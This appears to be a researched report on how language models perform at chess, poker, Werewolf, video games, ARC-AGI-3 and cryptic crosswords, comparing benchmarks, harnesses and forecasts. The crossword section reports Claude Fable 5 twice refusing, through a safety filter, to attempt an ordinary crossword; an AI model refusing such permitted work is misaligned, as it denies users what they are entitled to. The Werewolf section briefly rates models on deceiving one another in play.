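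### Higher and more scattered ratings in 2026

By February 2026, Google's Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash had the two highest ratings on Kaggle's chess leaderboard. In *Advancing AI benchmarking with Game Arena*, Kelly (2026), a product manager at Google DeepMind, reports a significant improvement over the Gemini 2.5 models but gives no figures. He also claims that language models play by pattern recognition and "intuition", much as people do, and cites their written reasoning, which mentions ideas such as king safety and pawn structure. This is weak evidence, because a model trained on chess books can write about king safety whether or not the idea determines its move.

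In May 2026, GPT-5.5 at medium effort overtook Gemini 3.1 Pro at the top of the LLM Chess leaderboard, with a rating of 1532 to Gemini's 1511, according to Doroshenko (2026) in the newsletter *AI Benchmark Digest*. Both ratings are about twice o3's, though the method differs slightly because the leaderboard now combines games against Dragon with games against the random mover.

ChessArena's main finding, that no model could beat Maia-1100, is also out of date. On 5 March 2026 Gemini 3.1 Pro won at least six games by checkmate, without making an illegal move, against Maia-1900, which imitates much stronger players than Maia-1100 does. The games are from the Lichess-scale leaderboard, which has some of the highest ratings for general models.

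ChessBench gives some of the lowest ratings. *ChessBench* (2026), a short document that Anthropic's chatbot Claude wrote from the benchmark's website, puts the best rating in July 2026 at 1149, for Gemini 3.1 Pro. A machine-written summary needs more caution than the website would, and this one contains an error. It says the best model forfeits at most 8.5% of its games through illegal moves, but that bound is for GPT-5.4, which has the best record of playing legal moves. The bound for Gemini 3.1 Pro, the highest-rated model, is 19%.

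The ratings of two models show how little the leaderboards agree:

| Leaderboard | Gemini 3.1 Pro | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| ChessBench, July 2026 | 1149 | 1119 |
| LLM Chess, May 2026 | 1511 | 1532 |
| AI Chess Leaderboard, reasoning category, April 2026 | 1869 | – |
| Lichess-scale leaderboard, November 2026 | 2178 (high effort) | 464 (medium effort) |

The 1869 figure comes from Doroshenko's April issue. The two models are nearly level on ChessBench and LLM Chess but more than 1,700 points apart on the Lichess scale, so subtracting a constant would not make the leaderboards' ratings comparable.

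### Why the ratings differ

A model's rating depends on the ratings testers assign to its opponents. Maia-1100 is named after the 1100-rated players it imitates, but the Lichess-scale leaderboard fixes its rating at 1628. A model that breaks even with Maia-1100 could therefore be rated 1100 or 1628, depending on which number the testers use. The notes to the *LLM Chess Leaderboard* also warn against comparing its Chess.com figures with FIDE ratings.

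**Lists of legal moves.** Given the FEN string, Grok 3 Mini scored 63.3% against the random mover when it could ask for the legal moves and 36.7% when it couldn't. o4-mini's score dropped from 95.0% to 86.7% without that option. In ChessBench, a list of legal moves raised Claude Opus's share of legal moves from 8% to 73%, according to the Claude-written summary. The summary cites this as evidence that models lack an adequate picture of the board. But some of the errors must have another cause, such as answers in the wrong format, because Claude Opus still failed in 27% of cases with the list, and choosing from a list requires no picture of the board.

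In *Chess as a Testbed for Language Model State Tracking* (2022), Toshniwal and colleagues trained transformers only on sequences of moves, and the networks learned to track the pieces and predict legal moves with high accuracy. This earlier result is evidence against the summary's claim that the defect is "architectural".

On the Lichess scale, 99.7% of Gemini 3.1 Pro's first attempts at a move were legal, compared with 97.6% for GPT-5.5. Suppose that a second illegal move loses the game, as it does for people under FIDE's laws, and that errors are independent. Over 50 moves, Gemini 3.1 Pro would forfeit about 1% of its games and GPT-5.5 about 34%. With unlimited retries, neither would forfeit any. A harness that penalizes illegal moves strictly can therefore give different scores to two models that play equally well when their moves are legal.

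A reasoning model may need tens of thousands of tokens for one difficult move, so a result can depend as much on the tester's budget as on the model. The blog post *LLMs and path autonomy* describes an informal match in which GPT-5.5 used up its allowance during the second game. The software then made random moves for it, and it lost to Claude.

For these reasons, a rating is most useful for comparing models within one harness. The best harness for estimating how a model would do against a grandmaster is the one closest to the conditions of the match. MP's market allows long reasoning but no engine, and its rules don't specify whether the model gets a list of legal moves. The lowest ratings may therefore be too pessimistic for this market, and the highest may depend on help that the model wouldn't get.

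### The strongest models in late 2026

In late November 2026, the highest-rated language model on the Lichess scale was Gemini 4 Carbon at medium effort, at 2243. It had played only 13 games, and its 95% interval ran from 2038 to 2449. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at high effort was rated 1996 after 61 games. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 was rated 1783 after four games, but its interval ran from 1410 to 2156, so the model could be stronger than Astra.

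The leaderboard also converts some of these figures to FIDE ratings, using a survey of people who play in both rating pools. It puts Gemini 4 Carbon at about 2130, Astra at 1760 and Opus 5.5 at 1520. Nobody knows whether a conversion based on people holds for language models, which make different kinds of mistakes. If it does, Gemini 4 Carbon would be expected to score about 4% against a player rated 2700.

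A model's general ability doesn't reliably predict its chess ranking. Gemini 3.1 Pro, released in February 2026, still outranks Astra, a newer model that does better on most other tests. More reasoning doesn't always help either, as GPT-5.6 Sol had about the same rating at its medium and extra-high settings. A forecaster who assumed that each new flagship model would play better chess than the last would have been wrong several times this year.

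### Epoch's chess puzzles

Puzzles avoid some of the problems with ratings because every model answers the same questions and nobody has to choose an opponent. Epoch AI's *Chess Puzzles* (2025) consists of 100 positions, each with one best move according to Stockfish. The model receives the position in FEN and gets credit only for that move. A random guess among 30 legal moves would be right about 3% of the time.

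Epoch generated the positions by computer to keep them out of training data. In each simulated game, the first six moves by each side are random, which takes the game out of known openings. Stockfish then plays on at a randomly chosen strength. After the game, Stockfish searches at full strength for positions with a single best move that the weaker version missed. The software drops positions in which that move captures an undefended piece, or takes a valuable piece with a less valuable one, because such answers are too obvious. Each suitable puzzle took about five games to produce.

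When Epoch published the benchmark in December 2025, every leading model scored below 40%. By July 2026, GPT-5.6 Sol had scored 64%, the best result among 55 entries, according to The Aggregate Digest's *AI Benchmark Digest* (2026). The same model was rated only about 1500 to 1600 on the Lichess scale at its higher settings, well behind Gemini 3.1 Pro.

Epoch released version 2 on 14 October 2026. That month an outside auditor, Generality Labs, approved the benchmark but found that several Claude models often ran out of tokens before submitting a move. Version 1 had counted those cases as wrong answers, so it probably understated Claude's chess ability. In version 2, the software prompts a model to continue if its reply breaks off, and prompts it to answer immediately if it uses up its full budget of a million tokens. Answers are now simply compared with the answer key, instead of being read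 by a language model. Epoch calls the new scores "broadly similar" but no longer displays the old ones, so the 64% is not a reliable baseline for small changes.

Epoch also gave 20 randomly chosen puzzles to five human players:

| Player | Rating | Correct | Average time per puzzle |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2400 | 15 of 20 (75%) | 2.0 minutes |
| B | 2035 | 15 of 20 (75%) | not reported |
| C | 2265 | 10 of 20 (50%) | 3.2 minutes |
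| D | 1700 | 9 of 19 (47%) | 6.5 minutes |
| E | 2000 (Chess.com) | 8 of 20 (40%) | 6.8 minutes |

Sampling error alone makes it unsafe to estimate a model's rating by placing its score on this list. If a player's true success rate is p, the standard error of the score on n puzzles is √(p(1 − p)/n). For 75% on 20 puzzles this is √(0.75 × 0.25/20), or 9.7 percentage points, so a 95% interval runs from about 56% to 94%. The gap of 25 percentage points between the scores of players B and C has a standard error of about 15, so luck could easily explain why B did better than someone rated 230 points higher.

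Even without that error, the table can't be used to convert puzzle scores into ratings. Players rated 2400 and 2035 have the same score, although the first would be expected to score 0.89 per game against the second. GPT-5.6 Sol's 64% falls between the score of a player rated 2265 and the scores of players rated 2035 and 2400. The comparison also puts the people at a slight disadvantage because their puzzles were harder than average. The models scored 5.4 points lower on that sample than on the full set.

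Chess puzzles test only part of what a game requires. The model is given a position known to have a single best move and needs to find that move only once. In a game, it also has to get through dozens of quiet positions without giving away a piece. Results on puzzles and games can therefore differ widely. *How well can LLMs solve chess puzzles?* (2024) reports that GPT-4o solved 50.1% of 1,000 puzzles and converts that score into a rating of 1790. A later version of GPT-4o won 3.3% of its LLM Chess games against an opponent that plays random moves, while a club player rated 1790 would win practically all of them.

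The human results also don't support the ratings between 2200 and 2800 that Claude and Grok assigned to a perfect puzzle score. A rising score does show that models are getting better at finding difficult moves in a position they can read, but fewer blunders over whole games would be stronger evidence of how well they would play in a match.

### mr_mino's games

The games that mr_mino plays for his own Manifold market resemble the milestone more closely than any puzzle does, because each is a complete game against a person with a FIDE rating. He had posted six by April 2026. Muse Spark repeatedly tried an illegal capture, and Claude Opus 4.7 lost a bishop because it didn't look ahead. The benchmarks count both kinds of failure.

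With one game per model, the series gives little information about any model's exact strength, but it can still test the leaderboards, because their ratings imply different results. On the estimated FIDE ratings above, Gemini 4 Carbon would have an expected score of 0.79 against mr_mino, who is rated about 1900, and GPT-6 Astra would have one of 0.31. If ChessBench's 1149 for Gemini 3.1 Pro were a FIDE rating, that model's expected score would be about 0.01. A single win for a Gemini model would be strong evidence against the lowest of these estimates.

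## Video games, bluffing games and games never seen before

A chess model that is given the current position before each move needs almost no memory of earlier moves. Both players can see the whole board, and the rules never change. In poker, by contrast, a player can't see the opponent's cards. In Werewolf, a party game, some players lie about who they are. Pokémon takes dozens of hours, so a player has to remember which caves and doors they have already tried. The puzzle games of ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark from the ARC Prize Foundation, come without instructions, so the player has to discover the rules and even the goal.

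Google added poker and Werewolf to Kaggle Game Arena in February 2026 because, as Kelly explains, people making real decisions rarely have the complete information that chess players have.

### Poker

*Game Arena* (Doerschuk-Tiberi, Yan and colleagues, 2026) reports a poker tournament between ten models that were current in February 2026. They played two-player, no-limit Texas Hold'em, in which each player holds two private cards, both share up to five face-up cards, and either may bet all their chips at any time. Each of the 45 pairs of models played 20,000 hands, for a total of 900,000.

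Poker needs such numbers because luck decides most single hands. To reduce the effect of luck further, the software dealt every series of 100 hands twice and swapped the seats, so that each model got the cards its opponent had held. Within a series, a model could read the full record of earlier hands, including the cards of a player who had folded. Casino players don't get to see folded cards, and seeing them makes it much easier to work out an opponent's habits.

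The results are in big blinds (the larger of the two compulsory bets) won per 100 hands. GPT-5.2 won 46.6, o3 29.7 and Grok 4 27.1, while Gemini 3 Pro lost 15.2 and GPT-5 mini lost 94.9. The ten results add up to zero because one player's winnings are another's losses. GPT-5 mini accounts for about two thirds of the losses, so a high figure may reflect skill at beating one very weak player. Grok 4 won 90% of its matches against GPT-5 mini but had a winning record against only three of its nine opponents.

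A fixed opponent gives a steadier standard. GTO Wizard, a company that sells poker training, has a program that plays far better than any human. Provost, Ilenic and colleagues (2026), in *GTO Wizard Benchmark*, had each model play 5,000 hands against it and corrected the results for luck. Every model lost. GPT-5.3 did best at its highest reasoning setting, losing 16 big blinds per 100 hands. GPT-4 lost 136, more than twice the 65 lost by a program that folded whenever it could. Grok 4 lost 60 and Claude Opus 4.5 lost 22, although Grok had finished ahead of Opus in Game Arena. The two tests differ in stack sizes and in what the models see of earlier hands, but one would expect this reversal if Grok's Game Arena winnings came mostly from weak opponents.

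Some of the mistakes resemble the illegal moves in chess. GPT-5.3 misread about 2% of its own hands, usually mistaking two cards of different suits for two of the same suit, and then kept playing based on the misreading.

The benchmark also doesn't show how much a model would lose by playing predictably. GTO Wizard's program approximates a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies in which no player can gain by changing only their own. In rock-paper-scissors, the equilibrium is to choose each option at random a third of the time. Someone who always plays rock against that strategy still breaks even on average, but would lose every round to an opponent who noticed. The poker program likewise doesn't adapt to its opponents, so it can't exploit their habits. Provost and colleagues found that GPT-5.3 re-raises before the first shared cards only with its very best hands, which a human professional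 would soon notice. The loss of 16 big blinds could therefore understate the model's weakness. Provost and colleagues also mention that strong professionals win about 5 big blinds per 100 hands, but they presumably win that from other people, so the two figures aren't directly comparable.

*PokerSkill* (2026) claims in its subtitle that language models can play expert-level poker without training or solvers. It tests GPT-5.5 and two Claude Opus models only against GTO Wizard's program, so the claim is untested against opponents who adapt.

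### Werewolf

In Game Arena's version of Werewolf, eight language models play. Two are secretly werewolves, and the others are four villagers, a doctor who can protect a player at night, and a seer who can learn another player's role. The werewolves kill at night. By day everybody talks and then votes to eliminate someone, so the werewolves have to lie convincingly, and the seer has to share what it has learned without becoming the next victim.

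A good model can lose because its teammates are bad or because it drew a difficult role, so Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues estimated each model's contribution in each role from 31,472 games. Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash ranked highest and helped their side in every role. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4.1 Fast hurt their side when they played the seer. The ratings measure how well models deceive and detect one another, and people might be harder or easier to fool.

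Gemini 3 Pro also led the chess table but lost money at poker, which GPT-5.2 won despite coming fourth at chess. Because results vary by game, a forecast of when models will "master games" has to specify which game it means.

Diplomacy, a board game in which players negotiate and break alliances, combines planning with persuasion. In June 2026, Accrue's *Markets by Metastable* listed a Manifold market at 56% on whether general-purpose models will beat the average score of human players at Diplomacy by 2028. Only 12 people had traded in it. Meta's Cicero reached human level in 2022, but its engineers built it for Diplomacy and joined a language model to a separate planning system, much as Queen joins one to a chess engine. The words "general purpose" in the market's title exclude such systems.

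### Games that take days

In January 2026, the blog Planned Obsolescence gave an 80% chance that by the end of the year a model would play Pokémon, or a similarly hard video game, at least as well as a typical ten-year-old. The forecast allowed no special training and no more help than Claude gets in *Claude Plays Pokémon*, a public stream. In August, the blog's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) counted the forecast as fulfilled. Claude Opus 4.7 had finished Pokémon Red in May, after about 112,000 steps spread over months, and Claude Fable 5 had finished Pokémon FireRed in June in about 50 hours. GPT-5.6 Sol has also beaten FireRed, using only images of the screen, according to OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro had finished Pokémon Blue in May 2025, but with a harness that read map information from the game's memory.

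A child would need roughly 50 hours to finish a Pokémon game. Planned Obsolescence argues that computation is a fairer measure than time, and estimates that a child's brain performs about 10^15 operations per second and a leading model about 4 × 10^11 per token. By those estimates, 50 hours of a child's play takes as much computation as 450 million tokens, so a model that finishes with fewer tokens has learned the game with less computation than the child. The estimate for the brain could easily be wrong by a factor of ten or more. The comparison also leaves out the model's training, during which it probably read many Pokémon guides.

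The blog's harder forecast was meant to exclude such guides. It gave a 20% chance that a model would win as often at Slay the Spire 2, a new card game, as a top player with 50 hours of practice. The forecast was still open in August, when agents in a harness built for the game had won 6 of 10 runs at the lowest difficulty and none of 21 runs two levels higher. OpenAI points to a run in which GPT-5.6 Sol beat a randomized daily challenge in the same game, which came out after the model's training cutoff. A single win is good evidence that the model hadn't memorised the solution, but it gives little indication of how often the model would win.

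*VideoGameBench* (2025) gives models less help. It consists of ten popular games from the 1990s, three of them secret, and a model gets only the screen image and a short description of the goals and controls. The games run in real time, so a model that takes too long to respond may lose a life. The best results in May 2025 were 0.48% on the full benchmark and 1.6% on a lighter version, by Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

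Forecasters on Metaculus' *What will be the highest average score among a selected subset* (2025) predict how far models will have come on part of this benchmark by 1 January 2028. In August 2025, the median of 30 forecasters was 64.2%, with quartiles of 39.1% and 88%. By June 2026, the estimate on Metaculus was 42.6%, from 57 forecasters. It fell while models were learning to finish Pokémon. Newer forecasters may have been more cautious than the first 30, or may have thought that success at a slow, turn-based game is weak evidence of success at fast ones. The estimate is for an average over a selected subset, so it can't be compared directly with the 0.48%. A model could reach it by getting two fifths of the way through every game, or by finishing some and failing at the rest.

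TextQuests tests models on 25 text adventures that Infocom published in the 1980s, which have no pictures or time pressure. Some take people more than 30 hours and hundreds of exact commands. The model can't use outside tools and has to learn by trial and error within one long session. Manifold's *In what year will AI achieve 90% of progress in TextQuests benchmark?* counts only results without clues. In September 2025 its prices were 31% for 2026, 10% for 2025 and 12% for each of the other five options. These prices put the median in 2027, but they are almost no evidence, because two people had staked Ṁ70 between them, and Accrue's list shows the same two traders and the same amount nine months later. The five equal prices suggest that nobody had traded those options.

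### ARC-AGI-3 and its two scores

Each ARC-AGI-3 game is a small, turn-based, two-dimensional world. The player has to infer what the objects do and what counts as winning by pressing controls and watching what happens. Before the release, ARC Prize tested the games on about 500 members of the public. The baseline for each level is the median number of actions among those who finished it, and a model's score depends on how its action count compares with that baseline.

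People can solve every game, but OpenAI estimates from the published logs that the average human tester would score 48% on the public games.

Every leading model scored below 1% when ARC Prize launched the benchmark in March 2026 (Buntz, 2026, *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark, near-perfect with custom adapter*). Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest, at 0.50%. On 3 September, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on the semi-private games with ARC Prize's Standard harness and 99.9% with another harness.

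The two harnesses differ in what the model keeps between moves. In the Standard harness it can carry forward only the notes that it chooses to write. The Provider Adapter uses OpenAI's own context management, which preserves the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and condenses long conversations instead of cutting them off. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the scores at each level of reasoning effort:

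| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| xhigh | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| high | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| none | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Astra scored 34 points more at the lowest setting with the adapter than at the highest setting without it. The best run with the adapter cost $18,817, compared with $26,098 without it.

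OpenAI had found the reason in July, when it investigated GPT-5.6 Sol's poor results. The official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action, and it also dropped the oldest messages once the record exceeded 175,000 characters. Sol therefore had to work out the game again at each move. When OpenAI retained the reasoning and condensed the history, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it wrote only about a sixth as many tokens.

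OpenAI concluded that a benchmark result always measures a model together with its settings, and advised people comparing models to use the settings in OpenAI's own products. In line with this, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports the 99.9% score and says that the model saturates the benchmark. ARC Prize defends the Standard harness because it gives every company's model the same interface. It also thinks a future artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defines as a system that can learn any skill a human can as efficiently as a human, should manage with that interface. It will now publish both scores. It calls Astra a step change, but is "not claiming that it is AGI", because the games have fixed mechanics and definite goals, unlike the real world.

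OpenAI is more convincing about what the model can do, because the adapter contains no hints about the games and the human testers remembered their own reasoning from one move to the next. ARC Prize has a stronger case on comparisons. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* acknowledges that many reports, including TNW's own, compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, which came from the Standard harness. On the same harness, the rise is from 7.8% to 62.7%, which is still very large for models released within months of each other.

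Strands Agents' *Our production SDK hit 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3* claims a similar gap for Claude Opus 5, which went from 30.16% to 99.95% with the company's harness, though this is a vendor's figure for its own product. ARC Prize also ran Astra in a third harness, which let it execute code. For a maze game, Astra wrote a program to find routes and later added others for fights and moving guards. The rules of MP's chess market forbid this kind of help, and ARC Prize treats the result as the joint work of a model and its tools.

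Suppose a prediction market had opened in March on whether a language model would score 90% on ARC-AGI-3 by the end of the year, without specifying a harness. On 3 September, ARC Prize would have provided evidence for both yes and no.

With the adapter, Astra at its highest setting used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize had thought that models might solve the games but would need many more actions than people.

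### Forecasts about any new game

ARC-AGI-3 leaves out most of what makes commercial games hard, such as enemies that don't wait for the player to act. Manifold's market *In 2028, will an AI be able to play randomly selected computer* covers shooters and flight simulators as well as strategy games. Programmers get days to connect the model to a game, but the model gets no practice. It has to play at least as well as an amateur who hasn't practised either, and improve at least about a tenth as fast. Doing so in over half the games is enough for a yes. The market stood at 47% in April 2026, with 551 traders, down from 60% on an older copy of the page.

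The traders disagree about the harness here too. One asked whether it could give the model a list of enemy coordinates, and another asked whether the game has to run in real time. A third asked whether half of the games on Steam, an online shop, would be enough, since many are visual novels with little gameplay. Another cited a newer benchmark, GameWorld, on which the best model scored 21% and people scored 84%.

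The game researcher Julian Togelius and his colleagues propose a stricter test, according to Popular Science's *Humans can still beat AI at video games*. One model would have to win the top 100 games on Steam or Apple's App Store, without training on any of them and in roughly the time a person needs.

The best-known bet that includes such a task is between Gary Marcus, a critic of generative AI, and Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI. *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?* lists ten tasks, and Brundage wins if AI can do eight of them by that date. The fourth is to "learn and master the basics of almost any new video game" within minutes or hours, and to solve original puzzles in the game's world.

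The rules partly settle which harnesses are allowed. They permit some tailoring to a task, with a suggested limit of about $1 million of computing and ten person-weeks of work, but rule out a system made for one task alone. General context management like OpenAI's should therefore be allowed, while a harness built only for Slay the Spire 2 probably shouldn't be. A panel of judges decides, and it may accept a task as feasible even if nobody has done it. Astra's results make the puzzle half of the task look within reach, but the "almost any" requirement is harder to meet while fast games remain a problem.

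Marcus staked $2,000 and Brundage $20,000. At those odds, Brundage would need about a 91% chance of winning to break even on average, but both men have promised to donate their stakes whatever happens, so the bet only decides who picks the charity. In January 2025, forecasters on Metaculus' *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage* gave Brundage a 17% chance. By June 2026, the forecast had fallen to 12%, based on 81 forecasters.

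That 12% is a poor guide to what forecasters think of the video-game task. Three of the ten tasks are to produce Pulitzer-calibre books, Oscar-calibre screenplays and Nobel-calibre discoveries, each with little or no human involvement. Brundage needs AI to manage at least one of these, even if it manages the other seven.

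## Cryptic crosswords and puzzle hunts

Testing a model on a cryptic crossword requires no opponent or rating scale. Each clue contains a definition of the answer and wordplay that leads to the same answer, so a solver who understands both parts knows that the answer is right. *The Times* of London publishes a new puzzle six days a week, and models can be compared with the expert solvers at its annual championship. In October 2026 a program made of language models solved all seven championship puzzles without a mistake, faster than any human competitor. Puzzle hunts use some of the same wordplay but come without instructions for using it, and models are much worse at them.

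### How a clue works

To solve the cryptic clue "Language model beheads little confused Alma (5)", a solver ignores the surface meaning and looks for the definition, which is nearly always at the beginning or the end. If "Language model" is the definition, the rest must be wordplay. "Confused" commonly signals an anagram, so the solver rearranges ALMA, perhaps into LAMA. The answer has five letters, so one is still missing, and "beheads little" supplies it if the solver takes the head of "little", which is L. L followed by LAMA makes LLAMA, the name of a family of language models from Meta.

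A strict editor might reject this clue, because "beheads" usually tells the solver to remove the first letter rather than keep it. Solvers often have to try a second reading of an instruction, and they know they have the right one when the wordplay and the definition give the same word.

Rozner, Potts and Mahowald count roughly 15 major types of clue in *Decrypting Cryptic Crosswords* (2021), and setters can combine them. A homophone clue replaces a word with one that sounds like it, such as "hiring" for "high ring". A container clue puts one string of letters inside another. A hidden-word clue contains the answer in its text, as in their example "Language model in somber text (4)", where the end of "somber" and the start of "text" spell BERT, an older language model.

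### Letters inside tokens

A person can see BERT in "somber text", but a language model may receive "somber" and "text" as single tokens, each represented by a number that doesn't show its spelling. To find BERT, the model must have learned how both words are spelled, and it must join the last three letters of "somber" to the first letter of "text". Anagrams are harder because the model has to keep track of every letter while changing their order.

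A model that reasons in text can first spell out the words "somber text" as s-o-m-b-e-r-t-e-x-t. Each letter is then a separate token that the model can use in later steps. The model can also count the letters in a candidate answer and reject the answer if the count is wrong.

Tokens are only part of the difficulty. Rozner and his colleagues found that T5, a language model from Google, could unscramble words surprisingly well even though it solved few real clues. In *Proving that Cryptic Crossword Clue Answers are Correct*, Andrews and Witteveen (2024) attribute the difficulty to the clues' misleading surface, their indirect definitions and the number of reasoning steps. Written reasoning helps with these too, because the model can try one split between definition and wordplay, see where it leads, and then try another.

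### The record up to 2024

Researchers published two large collections of clues in 2021. The first, Cryptonite, has 523,000 clues from British newspapers. A large version of T5, trained on most of them, solved 7.6% of the test clues, according to Andrews and Witteveen, while a program with hand-written rules solved 8.6%.

The second collection, by Rozner and colleagues, has 142,380 clues from *The Guardian*. They divided the clues into training and test sets in two ways. The random division allows the same answer to appear in both sets with different clues. The stricter division puts all answers with the same first two letters in the same set, so a model never trains on a test answer or a close variant of it.

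| Method | Random division | Strict division |
|---|---|---|
| Copying the answer of the most similar old clue | 6.1% | 0.0% |
| Hand-written rules | 7.3% | 7.3% |
| T5 | 16.3% | 1.1% |
| T5, after practice on simpler word tasks | 21.8% | 6.5% |

The copying method can't score on the strict division because no old clue has the right answer. T5's score fell almost as much, so most of its success on the random division probably came from answers that were in its training data. The hand-written rules did equally well on both divisions because they don't depend on old clues.

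*Language Models are Crossword Solvers* (Saha, Chakraborty et al., 2025) reported, from work done in 2024, that general language models did two to three times as well on cryptic clues as earlier systems. It also reported 93% accuracy on whole *New York Times* crosswords, which aren't cryptic. Better prompts helped 2024 models with cryptic clues but didn't bring them close to human experts. Andrews and Witteveen wrote in 2024 that the best methods scored below 20% on a realistic test, and that as cryptic solvers language models were little more than "comic relief" for experts.

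Experts set a high standard. In the qualifying round of the 2026 *Times* championship, 60 of the 113 entrants solved all 90 clues.

### Two championships

Siddhartha Chatterjee, a computer scientist at the University of Texas at Austin, ran a program called Darmok alongside the human entrants in 2025 and 2026. In 2025 it solved two of the three semi-final puzzles in seven minutes but stopped on the last with one clue unsolved, according to PuzzCulture's *Darmok* (2026). A reader of the crossword blog Times for the Times was pleased that Mark Goodliffe, who won the title for the 14th time that year, had beaten the AI solver.

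Chatterjee (2026) reports in *Darmok* that the next version solved all 210 clues on 10 October 2026. It completed the final in 6 minutes 52 seconds, while the human champion, Liam Hughes, took 10 minutes 5 seconds. Chloe Hutton finished faster than Hughes, in 8 minutes 9 seconds, but had one wrong answer, and the rules rank any grid with an error below every correct grid. This rule would also often penalise a program that gets 97% of clues right, because such a program has only a 40% chance (0.97^30) of completing a 30-clue grid without an error, if its errors are independent.

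Three of the five finalists made the same mistake on the clue "Wolf trap missing its lowest crosspiece? (5)". SNARF and SCARF both mean to wolf food, and both fit the crossing letters, S?A?F. Only SNARF fits the wordplay, because a trap is a SNARE and an E without its lowest bar is an F. A program that relied on the definition and the crossing letters would have had to guess.

These figures come from the program's builder, though PuzzCulture reports the same result for the final. In the final, Darmok ran three copies of itself and submitted the first grid any of them finished, which no human entrant can do. In the earlier rounds, it worked on three puzzles at once, and the organisers agreed to compare the sum of its three times with people's times.

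### How Darmok fills a grid

Earlier programs mastered American crosswords by listing hundreds or thousands of possible answers for each clue and searching for a combination that fits the grid. Every letter in an American grid belongs to two words, so a solver can check it against a crossing answer. In the *Times* grids that Chatterjee examined, 40% to 50% of the letters in each word belong to only that word. Long lists of candidates don't help much with cryptic clues either. When he asked models for up to ten answers to clues that an earlier version had missed, 96 of the 99 correct answers were the model's first or second suggestion.

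Darmok therefore sends each clue separately to Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Fable 5, and scores their answers. An answer gets 2 points if it comes from Gemini or if two models agree on it, and 1 point otherwise. The program needs a score of 2 to enter a word in the grid. It raises an answer's score if the answer fits the words already there, and lowers it if the answer conflicts with them. The program then sends the unsolved clues, with the letters it has found, to the same two models and GPT-5.6 Sol.

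Chatterjee illustrates this with "Make poor value bandages more expensive in A&E (9)", whose answer is PAUPERIZE. "More expensive" is UP, which goes between A and E to give AUPE. "Value" is PRIZE, which "bandages", or wraps around, AUPE. If only Claude proposes this answer, it has 1 point and the program doesn't enter it yet. Once the program has accepted TAPE-RECORD across the top, the shared P adds a point and it enters PAUPERIZE.

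Crossing letters help models a great deal. Of 71 clues that the program failed at first, models solved 63 when they tried again with some letters in place. Gemini solved 56% of clues with one known letter, 75% with two and 94% with three. That comparison exaggerates the effect of the letters themselves, because the groups contained different clues and the program often also supplied a list of matching dictionary words.

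Darmok also gave the whole puzzle to GPT-6 Astra in the background, to fill any remaining gaps. In the final, Astra had a complete and correct grid after 5 minutes 38 seconds, 74 seconds before the rest of the program finished. Astra, a general language model given a single prompt, would have beaten both Hughes and Darmok on its own. So a forecaster who had bet against a language model winning the championship couldn't have objected that Darmok was a special-purpose hybrid.

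### Where models stand against experts now

After the championship, Chatterjee gave each of the seven puzzles to single models three times, again with one prompt per puzzle.

| Model | Perfect grids | Median time | Main cause of failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 21 of 21 | 4 min 32 s | None |
| Claude Fable 5 | 19 of 21 | 14 min 54 s | Safety filter refused the puzzle |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 16 of 21 | 8 min 54 s | Time ran out |
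| Gemini 4 Argon | 15 of 21 | 4 min 33 s | Used up its tokens |

Most of the failures have little to do with wordplay. Gemini 4 Argon failed only on puzzles where it ran out of tokens, and Claude's two failures were refusals to attempt a crossword. Three attempts at the same puzzle aren't independent, so Astra's record amounts to seven successes on seven puzzles. A model that fails on 35% of puzzles would still solve seven in a row with probability 0.65^7, or about 5%, so Astra could be noticeably less reliable than its perfect score suggests.

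In the 43 daily puzzles before the championship, Darmok solved 1,259 of 1,261 clues and completed 41 grids perfectly, in a median time of 5 minutes 36 seconds. The best systems are therefore as accurate as leading human solvers on standard *Times* puzzles, and usually faster.

Language models do worse on single clues without crossing letters. Within the program's time limits, Claude Fable 5 solved 79.5% of 463 such clues and Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 70.6%. Gemini had 90 seconds per clue and ran out of time on a quarter of them, but when it answered, it was right 98.5% of the time. Many human solvers would also leave clues blank with only 90 seconds per clue and no crossing letters.

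Darmok's accuracy dropped slightly on *Mephisto*, a harder Sunday puzzle full of rare words. It solved 350 of 360 clues but completed only five of ten grids perfectly. One error was CARDAMOM for CARDAMUM. The wordplay, CARD plus the Scots word A-MUM, required a U, but no crossing word checked that square and the models used the everyday spelling.

A casual test in July 2026 had a very different result. Hawking (2026), in *I Gave the Hardest Cryptic Crossword I Could Find to a Bunch*, tried consumer chatbots on a difficult puzzle and reported that humans still win easily. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol were already out, so the difference is probably due to the puzzle, the chatbot versions or how long they could reason, rather than three months of progress.

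Forecasters had little warning of how fast this would change. A straight line from 7.6% in 2021 to the 20% ceiling of 2024 would have reached about 30% by October 2026. The tests behind those numbers differ too much to establish a real trend, but no reasonable line through them would have reached a perfect championship score by then.

### Turning wordplay into a proof

Darmok relies on agreement between models and never verifies the wordplay. Andrews and Witteveen tried to build a verifier. They trained a small language model on 5,371 clues explained by crossword enthusiasts. Given a clue and a proposed answer, this model marks the definition and writes out the wordplay. A larger model, a version of Gemini, then turns this into a short Python program made of claims that a computer can test.

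For "arrived with an artist, to get optical device (6)", the program contains four claims: "arrived" can mean CAME, RA abbreviates an artist (a member of the Royal Academy), CAME and RA together spell CAMERA, and a camera is an optical device. The verifier tests each claim. If one fails, the verifier returns an error message with a hint, and Gemini may rewrite the program up to five times.

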